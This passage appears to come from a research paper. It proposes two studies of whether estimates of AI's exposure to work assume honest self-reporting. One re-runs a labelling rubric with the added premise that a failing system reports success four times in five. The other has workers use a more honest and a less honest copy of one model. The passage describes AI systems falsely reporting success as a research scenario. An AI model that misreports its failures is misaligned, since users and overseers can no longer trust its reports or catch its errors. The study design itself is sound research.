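Researchers could easily test whether the exposure scores assume that AI systems report their failures honestly. They could have the same models apply the 2023 rubric twice, adding one sentence the second time: "When this system fails, it reports success four times in five." If many labels change from exposed to unexposed, the original scores assumed honest reporting. If few do, either the original scores already accounted for false reports of success or the models give no weight to checking. Asking the models to estimate checking time separately would show which.

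The second study would involve workers. Researchers would start, as Højmark and colleagues did, with two copies of one model trained to differ in how honestly they report, and confirm that both get the same share of tasks right. Randomly chosen staff would use one copy or the other for several months on tasks sorted by how hard they are to check. The researchers would record how many errors people caught, how long they spent checking and whether they kept using the system. If the hypothesis is right, staff should come to use the less honest copy less than the other on hard-to-check tasks as they discover its false reports. If they use both equally but miss more errors from the less honest copy, misreporting is causing harm that no comparison of exposure estimates would reveal.
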